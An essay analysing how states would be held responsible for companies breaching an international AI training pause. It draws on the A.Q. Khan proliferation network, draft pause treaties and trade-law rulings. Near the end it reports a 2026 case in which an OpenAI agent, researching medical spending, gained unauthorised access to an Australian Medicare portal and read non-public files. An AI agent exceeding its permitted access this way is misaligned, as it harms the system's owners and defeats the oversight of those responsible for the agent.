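The trading hub was Dubai. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan whose family ran a computer business there, had met Khan while selling air conditioning to the laboratory. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published what Tahir later told investigators. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Libyan officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 and afterwards in Casablanca and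 Dubai. Around 2001 Khan told Tahir that uranium gas and centrifuges had gone from Pakistan to Libya by air. Tahir had good reason to shift blame to Khan, so some of his account may be unreliable.

Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required roughly a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Khan's network ordered some of the parts from a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia. The factory's owner, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), had about 30 permanent staff there, and its majority shareholder was the Malaysian prime minister's son, the Taipei Times (2004) reported. The contract was worth about $3.4 million, and the staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry.

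Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise on the work. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the factory finished a part, told the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the files from the company's computers. SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, in the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which Tahir had sent from Dubai. The Malaysian police listed more than 25,000 parts in the containers, including 2,208 casings. Tahir claimed that the search missed castings from a Turkish supplier, which continued to Libya on the same ship, and that electrical equipment he sent two weeks later also arrived.

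The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure spurred Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his weapons programmes that December. Libya then named its suppliers. International inspectors were meanwhile pressing Iran about where its centrifuges had come from.

American officials had reportedly raised suspicions about Khan's laboratory with Pakistan in 2000. General Pervez Musharraf, who then ruled the country, pushed Khan out of the laboratory in March 2001 but made him a senior adviser. Musharraf later said the American information had been too vague to act on. In October 2003 two US diplomats brought him detailed evidence. Pakistan began detaining laboratory staff the next month, and on 1 February 2004 Khan reportedly signed a 12-page confession, which the government did not release.

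Three days later Khan apologised on television and said there had been "never ever any kind of authorization" from any government official, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Within a week the government was calling the pardon conditional and limited to the charges made so far. Khan recanted after Musharraf fell from power in 2008, and in 2009 Pakistan lifted its restrictions on him, which Washington called "regrettable", the association reported.

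### What the other governments did

Malaysia's police cleared SCOPE, which said that Tahir had misled it, and the authorities later detained Tahir under a security law that allowed indefinite detention without trial, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The police report is a good example of how a host state defends itself. In it, the police argued that the parts had ordinary industrial uses and that neither Malaysian law nor the NPT covered them. They added that most of the middlemen came from Europe, whose governments had stricter obligations.

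The argument about the NPT was generous to Malaysia. Article III bars members from providing equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material unless international inspectors can monitor the material. Parts cut to a centrifuge design look very much like such equipment. But members promised not to "provide" it, which leaves unclear whether a state provides what a private factory sells. A promise that "A will not train" has the same ambiguity.

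South African police raided a business near Johannesburg in September 2004 and found trunks of designs from Khan's laboratory, and the investigation led to four arrests. The United States did not impose sanctions until January 2009, when it targeted 13 individuals and three private companies (State Department, *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*, 2009). In the same announcement, the department thanked Pakistan, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and others for helping to shut the network down. In a cable that later leaked, the State Department (2009) told its diplomats to emphasise to the Pakistani government "that no sanctions will be imposed on governments".

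### Why they did not treat Pakistan as the author

Pakistan's denial was legally weaker than it sounded. Khan ran a state laboratory, and under the default rules a state answers for its officials, even when they disobey orders, unless they act in a purely private capacity. The millions of dollars that Khan reportedly banked abroad suggest that he acted privately. But he had the goods to sell only because of his office, and soldiers guarded the facilities. Attributing his conduct to Pakistan seems the better view, though a tribunal would have had difficulty reaching it.

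It remains unclear how far higher officials were involved. Khan reportedly told investigators that several army chiefs, including Musharraf, had known about his dealings with North Korea. A former American official recalled that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief, had warned him in January 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough US support. Beg denied that he had sought to help Iran. Pakistan charged four scientists and three retired officers, including brigadiers who had run security at the laboratory. But some Pakistani commentators argued that Khan had total control of the laboratory and that even the intelligence service could not enter. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he could not have operated without some cooperation from military personnel, but this is far from proof of a government decision.

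There was also no rule on which to base a finding against Pakistan. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid it to export centrifuges, and even a signed order from Musharraf would not have proved a breach. Other states could not easily have accused Pakistan of complicity in Libya's or Iran's breaches either, because a state that assists another's wrongful act is responsible only if the act would also be wrongful had it committed the act itself.

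Washington had more practical reasons. Since the 1970s American law had cut off aid to countries that deliver or receive enrichment technology outside international inspection. If the Bush administration had found that Pakistan itself made the sales, it would have had to stop its aid or defend an exception. At the time it was asking Congress for a five-year aid package worth $3 billion because it wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. It announced that it had no evidence of top officials' complicity and too little evidence to trigger the sanctions laws. Yet American officials said that they had not asked for access to Khan, the main witness, and did not need it, which made it less likely that they would find enough evidence.

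This had happened before. From 1985 the US president had to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device before aid could flow. Presidents kept certifying this, in increasingly guarded terms, while Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1990, the year after that army left, the first President Bush could no longer certify it. Washington denied that the withdrawal and the decision were connected. Still, the automatic penalty appears to have made an honest finding harder to make, and a pause that collapses once a breach is found could have the same effect on B.

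The restraint had drawbacks. At the end of 2004 American officials still had little new information from Pakistan about where Khan had obtained the bomb design he sold to Libya. In 2006 Pakistan released Mohammad Farooq, the alleged coordinator of the network's foreign supplies. A member of Congress complained about the release at a hearing of the House International Relations Committee (2006), but accepted that Washington should not press Pakistan "to a destabilizing degree". The State Department wrote in 2009 that the network had "irrevocably changed the proliferation landscape". By then, no state had paid anything for the network's actions.

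Blaming Pakistan might not have gone better. Aid cut-offs had not stopped it from building its own bomb, and Musharraf's grudging cooperation helped to end the sales. But other governments could reasonably conclude that a televised apology and a few arrests would satisfy Washington if it needed their help with something else.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to make binding rules, according to a Chatham House briefing. The rules therefore also apply to states outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, which then had a seat on the Council and voted for them. Every state must refuse support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such activity. It must also control the relevant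 materials at home, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*.

In effect, the Council imposed on every state a duty to legislate like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Malaysia could no longer answer that its law had no provision on the subject, because the lack of one would itself be a violation. Malaysia did not pass a general export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, until 2010.

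*UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The head of a government laboratory who sells centrifuges without permission is therefore a non-state actor, even though the default rules might well treat his sales as the state's own. Pakistan could vote for that text without contradicting its account of Khan. Drafters of a pause should be careful with this definition, since it would let A disown a ministry team that trained a forbidden model against orders.

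### Three devices a pause could copy

Several draft treaties to halt AI already borrow from these texts, and the record suggests what would carry over.

A pause could adopt the space treaty's system of licensing with continuing supervision. Each member would require a licence for any training run above a set size and would monitor licensed runs while they were under way. The Swarm case shows a weakness in this system. The FCC made the right decision, but nobody checked at the launch site that it was being followed, and the FCC took about two months to learn of the breach. A similar delay would cover more than half of the 100-day run in the invented case. Penalties would also have to be larger. Renting 10,000 chips for 100 days comes to 24 million chip-hours, or $48 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and a fine of $900,000 would do little to deter a company that can afford that. A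 more useful safeguard would probably be to require data centres to see the licence before they supply the chips, much as the FCC put pressure on launch companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to criminalise banned conduct by their nationals abroad. A Swiss engineer in Malaysia and a Sri Lankan trader in Dubai could each work where local law was weak, but a home state with such a rule can act against its citizens once they return or if they keep money at home. For AI, the rule would have to cover companies as well as people. One way is the ultimate-parent test, which assigns a company the nationality of the state where its top parent company has its headquarters. The subsidiary in C would then count as A's company, and A would have to forbid its run as if it were at home. A's police still could not enter the data centre, but A could freeze the parent's accounts and prosecute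 its directors, which should be enough to restrain a firm that wants to keep doing business in A.

If the pause treaty borrowed joint answerability from the Liability Convention, every member with a link to the run would answer for it. In the invented case, A would answer as the home state and B as the supplier state. C would not, because a treaty between A and B cannot bind it. B would no longer be only the accuser, and would have a strong reason to ask where its chips were going before it exported them.

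States can divide compensation under the Liability Convention, but they cannot divide a right to resume training in the same way. If A and B both answer for the run, it is unclear which of them may suspend the pause. Joint responsibility would work better as a shared duty to stop the run, with A acting against the parent company and B cutting off support for the chips. B could then suspend the pause only after doing its part.

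## What draft treaties to halt AI say about companies and outside countries

A treaty pausing AI could itself specify who is responsible for what companies do, and several people have tried to draft one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed attempt from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. MIRI's staff expect that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with current methods would cause human extinction. The draft has fifteen articles and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

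None of the articles sets a general rule on when a member is responsible for a company's conduct. That depends on the verb in each duty. A member must "prevent" some conduct, must not "permit" other conduct, and must "ensure" or "report" a few things.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Members ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored data centre.

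Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They set the ban slightly below the mid-2025 frontier to leave room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have exceeded the limit.

The limit in the hypothetical case was ten times higher than this ban's. MIRI estimates that 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, so the subsidiary in C would exceed the ban's limit on the second day. When B finds out on day 60, A can no longer prevent this and can only stop the rest of the run.

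### Companies at home

Article I requires each member to prohibit and prevent work towards superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV requires each member to ban training runs above the cap, conduct none itself, and not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Under Article II, an unauthorised run above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state alleging a breach need not prove what the company was aiming for.

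This looks like a due-diligence rule. In 2007 the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available, and a government can hardly be said to permit what it could not have discovered. But a member that passes no ban is in breach at once, even if no company has trained anything.

The reporting duty is much stricter. Article IV obliges each member to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, including runs by private companies, and makes no exception for runs the government doesn't know about. On a literal reading, A would be in breach whenever a company at home hid a forbidden run, however good A's inspectors were, and the milder wording about permitting would rarely matter. A tribunal might limit the duty to runs A could have known about, but the text offers little support for that.

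Article V has the same problem. Each member "ensures" that all the larger groups of chips are in declared facilities, and must locate them within 120 days. Yet MIRI's timetable gives members until the second year to register the smallest of these groups, so a strict reading could put nearly every member in breach on day 121. The drafters wrote "reasonable efforts" into a neighbouring clause on newly assembled clusters, which makes it harder to argue that "ensures" requires only reasonable efforts. China would have particular reason to worry, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

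### The same company abroad

The hypothetical case depends on what "jurisdiction" means, and Article II defines twenty terms but not that one. If jurisdiction means territory, the run in C is outside A's jurisdiction. If it includes a state's own companies wherever they operate, A must control the parent, but the parent might argue that a subsidiary registered in C conducted the run.

B could instead rely on another part of Article I, which forbids members to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and has no geographic limit of its own. But the clause continues "as described in this Agreement", which refers to articles that do have such a limit, so it could be read either way.

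Article VIII, on research, reaches further across borders. Members may not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising or publishing it, or by supplying chips for it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that this covers work split among countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third, an arrangement very close to the invented case.

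The clause still might not cover the run in C, for two reasons. First, restricted research means things like better training methods and more efficient chip designs, and a company that trains a model by scaling up a known method may not be doing any such research. Second, the clause binds "Parties", meaning states. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, also describes it as a rule about what signatories may do. In a post a week after the draft, MIRI described the same duty as binding "Parties and their persons" anywhere, but the words "and their persons" are not in the treaty text. Adding them, and extending the clause to training runs, would probably help B more than anything else in Article VIII.

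### Countries that stay outside

Members have fairly limited duties regarding outside countries. Article I requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other members take to stop work on superintelligence there. If B imposed sanctions on C, A could comply by not interfering. Under Article X, members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in outside countries, which weakens any claim that A should have known about the data centre.

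The denial of chips has more force. Under Article VI, the coalition's technical body would presumptively deny sales of AI chips to outside countries or to "entities outside a Party State". The presumption depends on where the buyer is located, so a subsidiary in C would face it even though its parent is in A.

Under this clause, B, the accuser in the invented case, would itself be in breach unless the technical body had approved the sale, because B's government licensed the export to C and the licence is its own act. If the manufacturer had shipped the chips without a licence, it would be unclear, as under the NPT, whether B was in breach, because the clause forbids only a "Party" to sell. Chips that reached C before the pause would stay there.

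Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used them. Scher and colleagues discuss tightening this arrangement. They do not discuss a member's company renting chips in an outside country, though a company avoiding the cap would naturally go there.

Article XII allows a member to take what the draft calls protective actions if there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor", inside or outside the pause, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the main articles. Where there is time, the member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Other members promise not to retaliate.

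B would not have to show that A was responsible for anything, so Article XII resembles a no-fault trigger, except that it allows B to destroy the project but not to train. A has agreed to this in advance, but C has not. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few international lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

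### Who decides, and whether B may resume

Under Article XI, B can raise a concern, and A must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can find a violation and then require more monitoring, make A give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. If A is one of them, it can block both a finding against itself and a surprise inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen that approves inspections by majority vote. That would be fairer to an accuser, though it seems unlikely that either government would let thirteen other members outvote it on this subject.

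The draft has no clause that lets B suspend its own obligations because A broke the pause. B may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but only on twelve months' notice, three times what Finke recommends. If B withdrew because a company from A broke the rules, it would have to spend that year sending its larger clusters of chips to a place abroad that the Council approves, or disabling them. This is consistent with the drafters' fear that any superintelligence would be fatal, in which case a second country racing to build one helps nobody. But a government that joined only because its rival did would probably want something closer to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, and it would be unclear whether the treaty's own procedures had displaced the right to suspend under that article.

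### The 2023 and 2025 proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation from 10²¹ FLOP. Each member "undertakes to prohibit" the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the ban's threshold, by civilians or the military. It must also take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and regularly test whether it can detect a training run and stop it before or immediately after it crosses that threshold.

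This is also a due-diligence rule, and in one way it is better than MIRI's, because a failed test would reveal weaknesses in a government's enforcement before any company had exploited them. If A passed the law, tested its response and stopped the company promptly, B would have no claim.

Miotti's draft treaty has no specific clause on companies that train abroad or on countries that stay out, although it would enter into force after only two states had ratified it. Members would have to regulate developers who work "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which raises the same question as in MIRI's draft. They would also have to report suspected work on highly dangerous systems to the Security Council, and this duty isn't limited to work on their own territory. Once A learned of the run in C, it might have to report its own company. A member could leave on six months' notice without giving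 up any chips.

The two texts differ on published weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people using those models, so their draft caps only further training, at 10²³ FLOP. Even that cap would be hard to police, because on their figures 16 H100s, which anyone may keep unmonitored, need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but about 73 days to reach 10²³. Miotti's ban on possession and use has no exception for older models, so members would have to outlaw files already on many private computers.

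| Conduct | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains above the ban at home | Due diligence, but close to strict if the run went unreported | Due diligence |
| It does so in an outside country | Unclear, depends on "jurisdiction" | No specific clause |
| A laboratory of an outside country does so | Members may act against it, with no finding against any member | Members report serious suspicions |
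| Someone uses an older model with open weights | Allowed, with a cap on further training | Members must ban it |

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, outlines a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold under audit, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. This is something like a no-fault trigger, since a pause would depend on a finding that a model is dangerous, even if nobody had broken a promise. Some government would have to enforce the stop order, and drafters would still have to decide whether that government is responsible when a company ignores the order or moves the work elsewhere.

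### What verification cannot yet show

Baker and colleagues list two questions of blame among the unsolved problems of verification. Inspectors who find a forbidden run may be unable to tell whether the cloud provider or its customer is at fault, or whether a government backed the company. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties on providers and host governments could help.

Such duties should help a good deal with the provider. A firm that rents out 10,000 chips knows who is paying for them and for how long, even if it cannot see the customer's program. If it must report large rentals and does not, it is at fault for that alone. Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty would go further by making data centre operators declare what their chips are doing and letting inspectors rerun the declared work. A mismatch would show that a declaration was false, but would not by itself show whether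 the operator lied or the customer had lied to the operator.

Reporting helps less in showing that a government was behind the run. If A received a report and did nothing, B would have a due-diligence claim without needing to know who ordered the run. But a government that wanted the run could tell the provider not to report it, and from outside that would look the same as a careless provider failing to report. The difference matters even if A is in breach either way, because A can stop a rogue company, whereas a government that ordered one secret run may well order another.

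Neither duty binds anyone in C unless C adopts it. B, which supplies the chips, might still obtain such reports by making them a condition of export.

### Moving forbidden work abroad

MIRI's post on outside countries responds to the objection that a partial pause is pointless because others will carry on. It concedes much of this, accepting that members could secretly collaborate with outside countries and move research to places nobody monitors, which would undermine trust in the agreement. MIRI has governments in mind, but a company can also move work abroad for its own reasons, and B would have trouble telling whether the government or the company was behind the move.

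MIRI's main reply is that outside countries would lack the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that TSMC needs. If the countries that control those steps join, outsiders cannot easily replace chips that wear out. This seems right over a decade but much less reassuring over the first few years. By MIRI's table, 1,000 H100s reach the banned amount of training compute in under twelve days, so a modest stock left in C would allow many forbidden runs before it wore out.

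Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring starts. MIRI answers that a country short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage, and the ban on research inside member countries should slow progress everywhere. But a month later MIRI published an analysis titled "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". If that is even roughly right, "many years" looks optimistic, although catching up is presumably faster partly because there are leaders to copy.

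Another objection is that firms in outside countries could undercut firms that obey the pause, which would then lobby their governments to leave it. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from outside countries and giving countries that join access to the coalition's computers. An import ban would also help against the subsidiary in C, because its parent presumably wants to sell the model at home.

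The last objection is that some country may race for superintelligence, hoping to finish before anyone can intervene, and that treaty members unsure of stopping it would then join the race. MIRI's answer is escalating pressure, and it cites North Korea and Iran as examples. North Korea is an awkward example because it built its weapons despite the sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It also needed years, which gave other governments time to argue about a response, whereas a training run of a few weeks would give them very little.

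## A company trains a forbidden model at home

Suppose the company from A rents its 10,000 chips in A itself. This case is simpler because A's law applies to everyone involved and A's police can enter the data centre. At 40 percent use, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the run passes the limit of 10²⁵ on day 29. By day 60, when B complains, the run has reached about twice the limit. A's ministry says it knew nothing.

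The ministry could be telling the truth, but if A promised to prevent such runs, its ignorance is harder to excuse than when the run was in C, because at home A can inspect data centres and require their operators to name large customers.

### Healey's scale of state involvement

"Its own act" and "a failure to prevent" are broad categories, and governments can be involved in a company's breach in many ways. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sets out a finer scale for cyberattacks, with ten degrees of national responsibility. Jason Healey thought analysts suffered from "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot say which nation was behind an attack until technical forensics have identified the attackers. He wanted governments to ask how far a nation was responsible. In TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012),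 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich recommended the list as a starting point for debate, though he had not heard anyone use its terms.

The scale also works for a training run. The right-hand column of this table applies if the pause obliges A to prevent runs above the limit.

| Healey's category | The run in A | Consequence for A |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | A has banned such runs and stops this one when it learns of it | None |
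| State-prohibited but inadequate | A tries to stop the run and fails | None, if A did all it reasonably could |
| State-ignored | A's ministry knows and does nothing | A breaches its duty to prevent |
| State-encouraged | Ministers urge companies to beat B whatever the limit | A breaches its duty to prevent |
| State-shaped | A gives the project money or chips | A breaches its duty, and the support may be a separate breach |
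| State-coordinated | Officials suggest how large the run should be | Disputed, because the suggestion may amount to direction |
| State-ordered | The ministry orders the company to train | The run is A's own act |
| State-rogue-conducted | Staff of a government laboratory train the model against orders | The run is A's own act |
| State-executed | The defence ministry trains the model | The run is A's own act |
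| State-integrated | Ministry staff and company engineers train it together | The run is A's own act |

A government that really did not know about the training fits none of these rows well. Its place in the table depends on what it does next and can change quickly. A could be near the top on day 60, fall to "state-ignored" by day 70 if it does nothing, and end near the bottom if it takes over the project.

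The scale has to apply to the training run rather than the company, because most leading laboratories are "state-shaped" in some sense. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Chinese state funds have invested in laboratories such as Zhipu. If such ties were enough, every breach by a leading laboratory would count as involving its government.

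### What Washington can compel

No federal law caps the size of a training run, so the United States would need a new one to carry out a pause. Existing state laws would not help much. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws apply only from 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither would cover the run in the invented case, and neither lets officials stop a run because of its size.

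U.S. states still matter to Washington's responsibility, because international law treats California's officials as organs of the United States. If a company told California's regulator about a forbidden run and the regulator ignored the report, that would count as the United States ignoring it.

Six firms must hire auditors under September's voluntary accord with the White House. Those auditors might notice an unreported training run, but the accord gives the government no power to shut it down.

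That leaves emergency powers, which fit the case poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in response to a threat, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. An American company using American computers would have a good defence, unless its foreign investors gave the government grounds to act. The Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority and allocate scarce materials and facilities. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could try to halt the run by allocating the data centre's chips to other work, but the company would sue at once.

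The company might well win in court, but perhaps not soon enough. The Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule against President Truman after he seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike. On day 60 the run has only 40 days left, so even an unlawful order might last long enough to stop it.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot rely on its own law to justify breaking a treaty, so a lack of domestic power to enforce the treaty is no excuse. American courts will not enforce many treaties until Congress passes a statute, so a president could join a pause that he had no clear power to enforce. If a company then trained above the limit, B could reasonably blame the United States for not passing the statute.

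### What Beijing can compel

China has no general licensing requirement for training either. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain services to the public. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could lawfully train a model in private without asking for permission.

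Beijing has other ways to learn about a run and to stop it. Companies with enough Communist Party members on staff must accommodate a Party organisation. In state-owned firms the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them, while in private firms its formal role is closer to guidance and supervision. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so the security services could demand information about a run or a copy of the model. Companies also need a licence to export listed technologies, which could help Beijing keep the model in the country. State funds hold stakes in AI firms as well. In 2021 a state-backed investor reportedly took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, with a seat on its board.

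Didi, a private ride-hailing company, shows how these powers work in practice. It listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had suggested that it wait. Four days later China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, and in 2022 it fined Didi about $1.2 billion. So a private Chinese company can disregard what officials want, but Beijing can punish it within days.

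Under the Nicaragua and Bosnia rulings, China's intelligence law does not by itself make a company's conduct attributable to the state, because a power to give an order is not evidence that anyone gave one. American officials nevertheless often cite the law as proof that every Chinese company serves the state.

Under a due-diligence rule, the same powers would count against China. The International Court of Justice expects more from a state that can do more, so a Chinese claim that a laboratory had refused to stop would not be very convincing. A claim of ignorance would also be harder to believe, because China watches its companies closely. In the Corfu Channel case, the court inferred that Albania knew about the mines partly because it watched the channel so closely. Still, Party membership does not make an engineer an official, and the state does not automatically know what the engineer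 knows.

A tribunal might therefore excuse Washington but blame Beijing for the same ignorance, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Negotiators can avoid this by writing into the pause agreement what each government must do, such as register large groups of chips. Each government would then have to obtain any powers it lacks, and a tribunal would not have to guess how much either could detect.

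### Ownership and authority at the World Trade Organization

The United States and China have already disputed when a company counts as part of the state. The US Commerce Department imposed extra duties on Chinese pipes, tyres and sacks to offset subsidies, which included cheap steel and other materials from state-owned firms. The subsidy rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) cover support from a government or "any public body". Washington argued that a firm is a public body if the government controls it, and relied mainly on majority ownership to show control.

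In the WTO dispute known as DS379, a panel accepted that the United States could treat steel mills as public bodies because they were majority state-owned. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2011) reversed that finding, holding that a public body must possess or exercise governmental authority and that majority ownership is not enough. It did allow the United States to treat state-owned commercial banks as public bodies, as IELP Blog's *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011) explains, because Washington had evidence about how the government ran the banks, including a law that told them to lend in line with state industrial policy.

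If a pause used Washington's ownership test, China would answer for a training run by China Telecom, a state-owned phone company that trains its own models, but not for one by DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund. The United States would answer for almost nobody, since private investors own its leading laboratories. The test could even miss Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, because a subsidiary of Honeywell runs it for the government. Beijing would object, and it could escape the test by selling shares in its companies until the state held less than half.

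The authority test would let both governments off too easily, although it looks more even. Training a commercial model is not a governmental function, so China Telecom would probably count as private unless B had evidence like the evidence on the banks. The test could also make a state answer for conduct unrelated to a company's public powers. In 2019 the Appellate Body held that once a firm is a public body, investigators need not connect each transaction to a government function. If Washington gave one laboratory legal power to inspect its competitors, the laboratory might become a public body, and on that logic the United States would answer for its training too. Article 5 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility avoids this, because it covers only what a body does with its governmental powers.

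Either test would also take too long to apply. China brought another case on the same question, DS437, in May 2012. In 2019 the Appellate Body ruled on whether the United States had complied with the original decision. In January 2022 an arbitrator let China retaliate by $645 million a year, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. Almost ten years passed between the complaint and the award, though other issues contributed to the delay.

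A pause could more safely borrow the trade-law rule that investigators may decide on the facts available if a government withholds information. If A refused to show who had paid for a training run, B could likewise decide on the facts available, provided A could do the same to B.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia

A 2026 incident shows whom a government blames when a foreign company's AI system appears to break the law on the government's computers. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Investigators found no evidence that it accessed patient records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, according to Information Age's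 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "Australia's extreme concern" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon began with an apology, but Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company should have told Australia much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

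In its formal response in November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. This would be a due-diligence rule for companies. OpenAI itself is unlikely to face charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

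Australia does not appear to have publicly held the United States responsible for the breach. Albanese made no claim against it, and his ministers are not known to have asked it for an explanation or compensation. Instead, the government cited the breach in support of a call by more than 20 countries for control of frontier models, which Australia had joined on 21 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Experts worried more about American complaints against Australia. The Trump administration already resented Australia's levies on online platforms and its social media ban for under-16s, and new AI rules could add to the friction, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

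Australia would have had a weak legal case anyway. Its published position, from 2017, is that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful cyber activity from its territory if it knows about the activity and can stop it. The intrusion ended long before OpenAI noticed it, and nothing suggests that any American official knew in June. The United States would be near the top of Healey's scale, since American law forbids unauthorised access to computers but nobody was watching this agent.

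Canberra could still have protested to Washington without proving any of this. International law allows countermeasures only against the responsible state, but the American law professor Eichensehr points out that it does not specify whether lesser responses need attribution at all. Canberra therefore chose restraint, but because the harm was minor and the two countries are close allies, its choice is weak evidence of how rivals would behave under a pause. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might well have taken the matter up first with the American ambassador.

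### The first days after discovery

OpenAI found the breach only by searching its records, and it was using about 7,000 chips to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A ministry could not run such a search for every laboratory, so A needs its companies to keep records and report what they find. The Australian files show how slowly a report can move through a government. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before staff read it. They confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard on the ninth.

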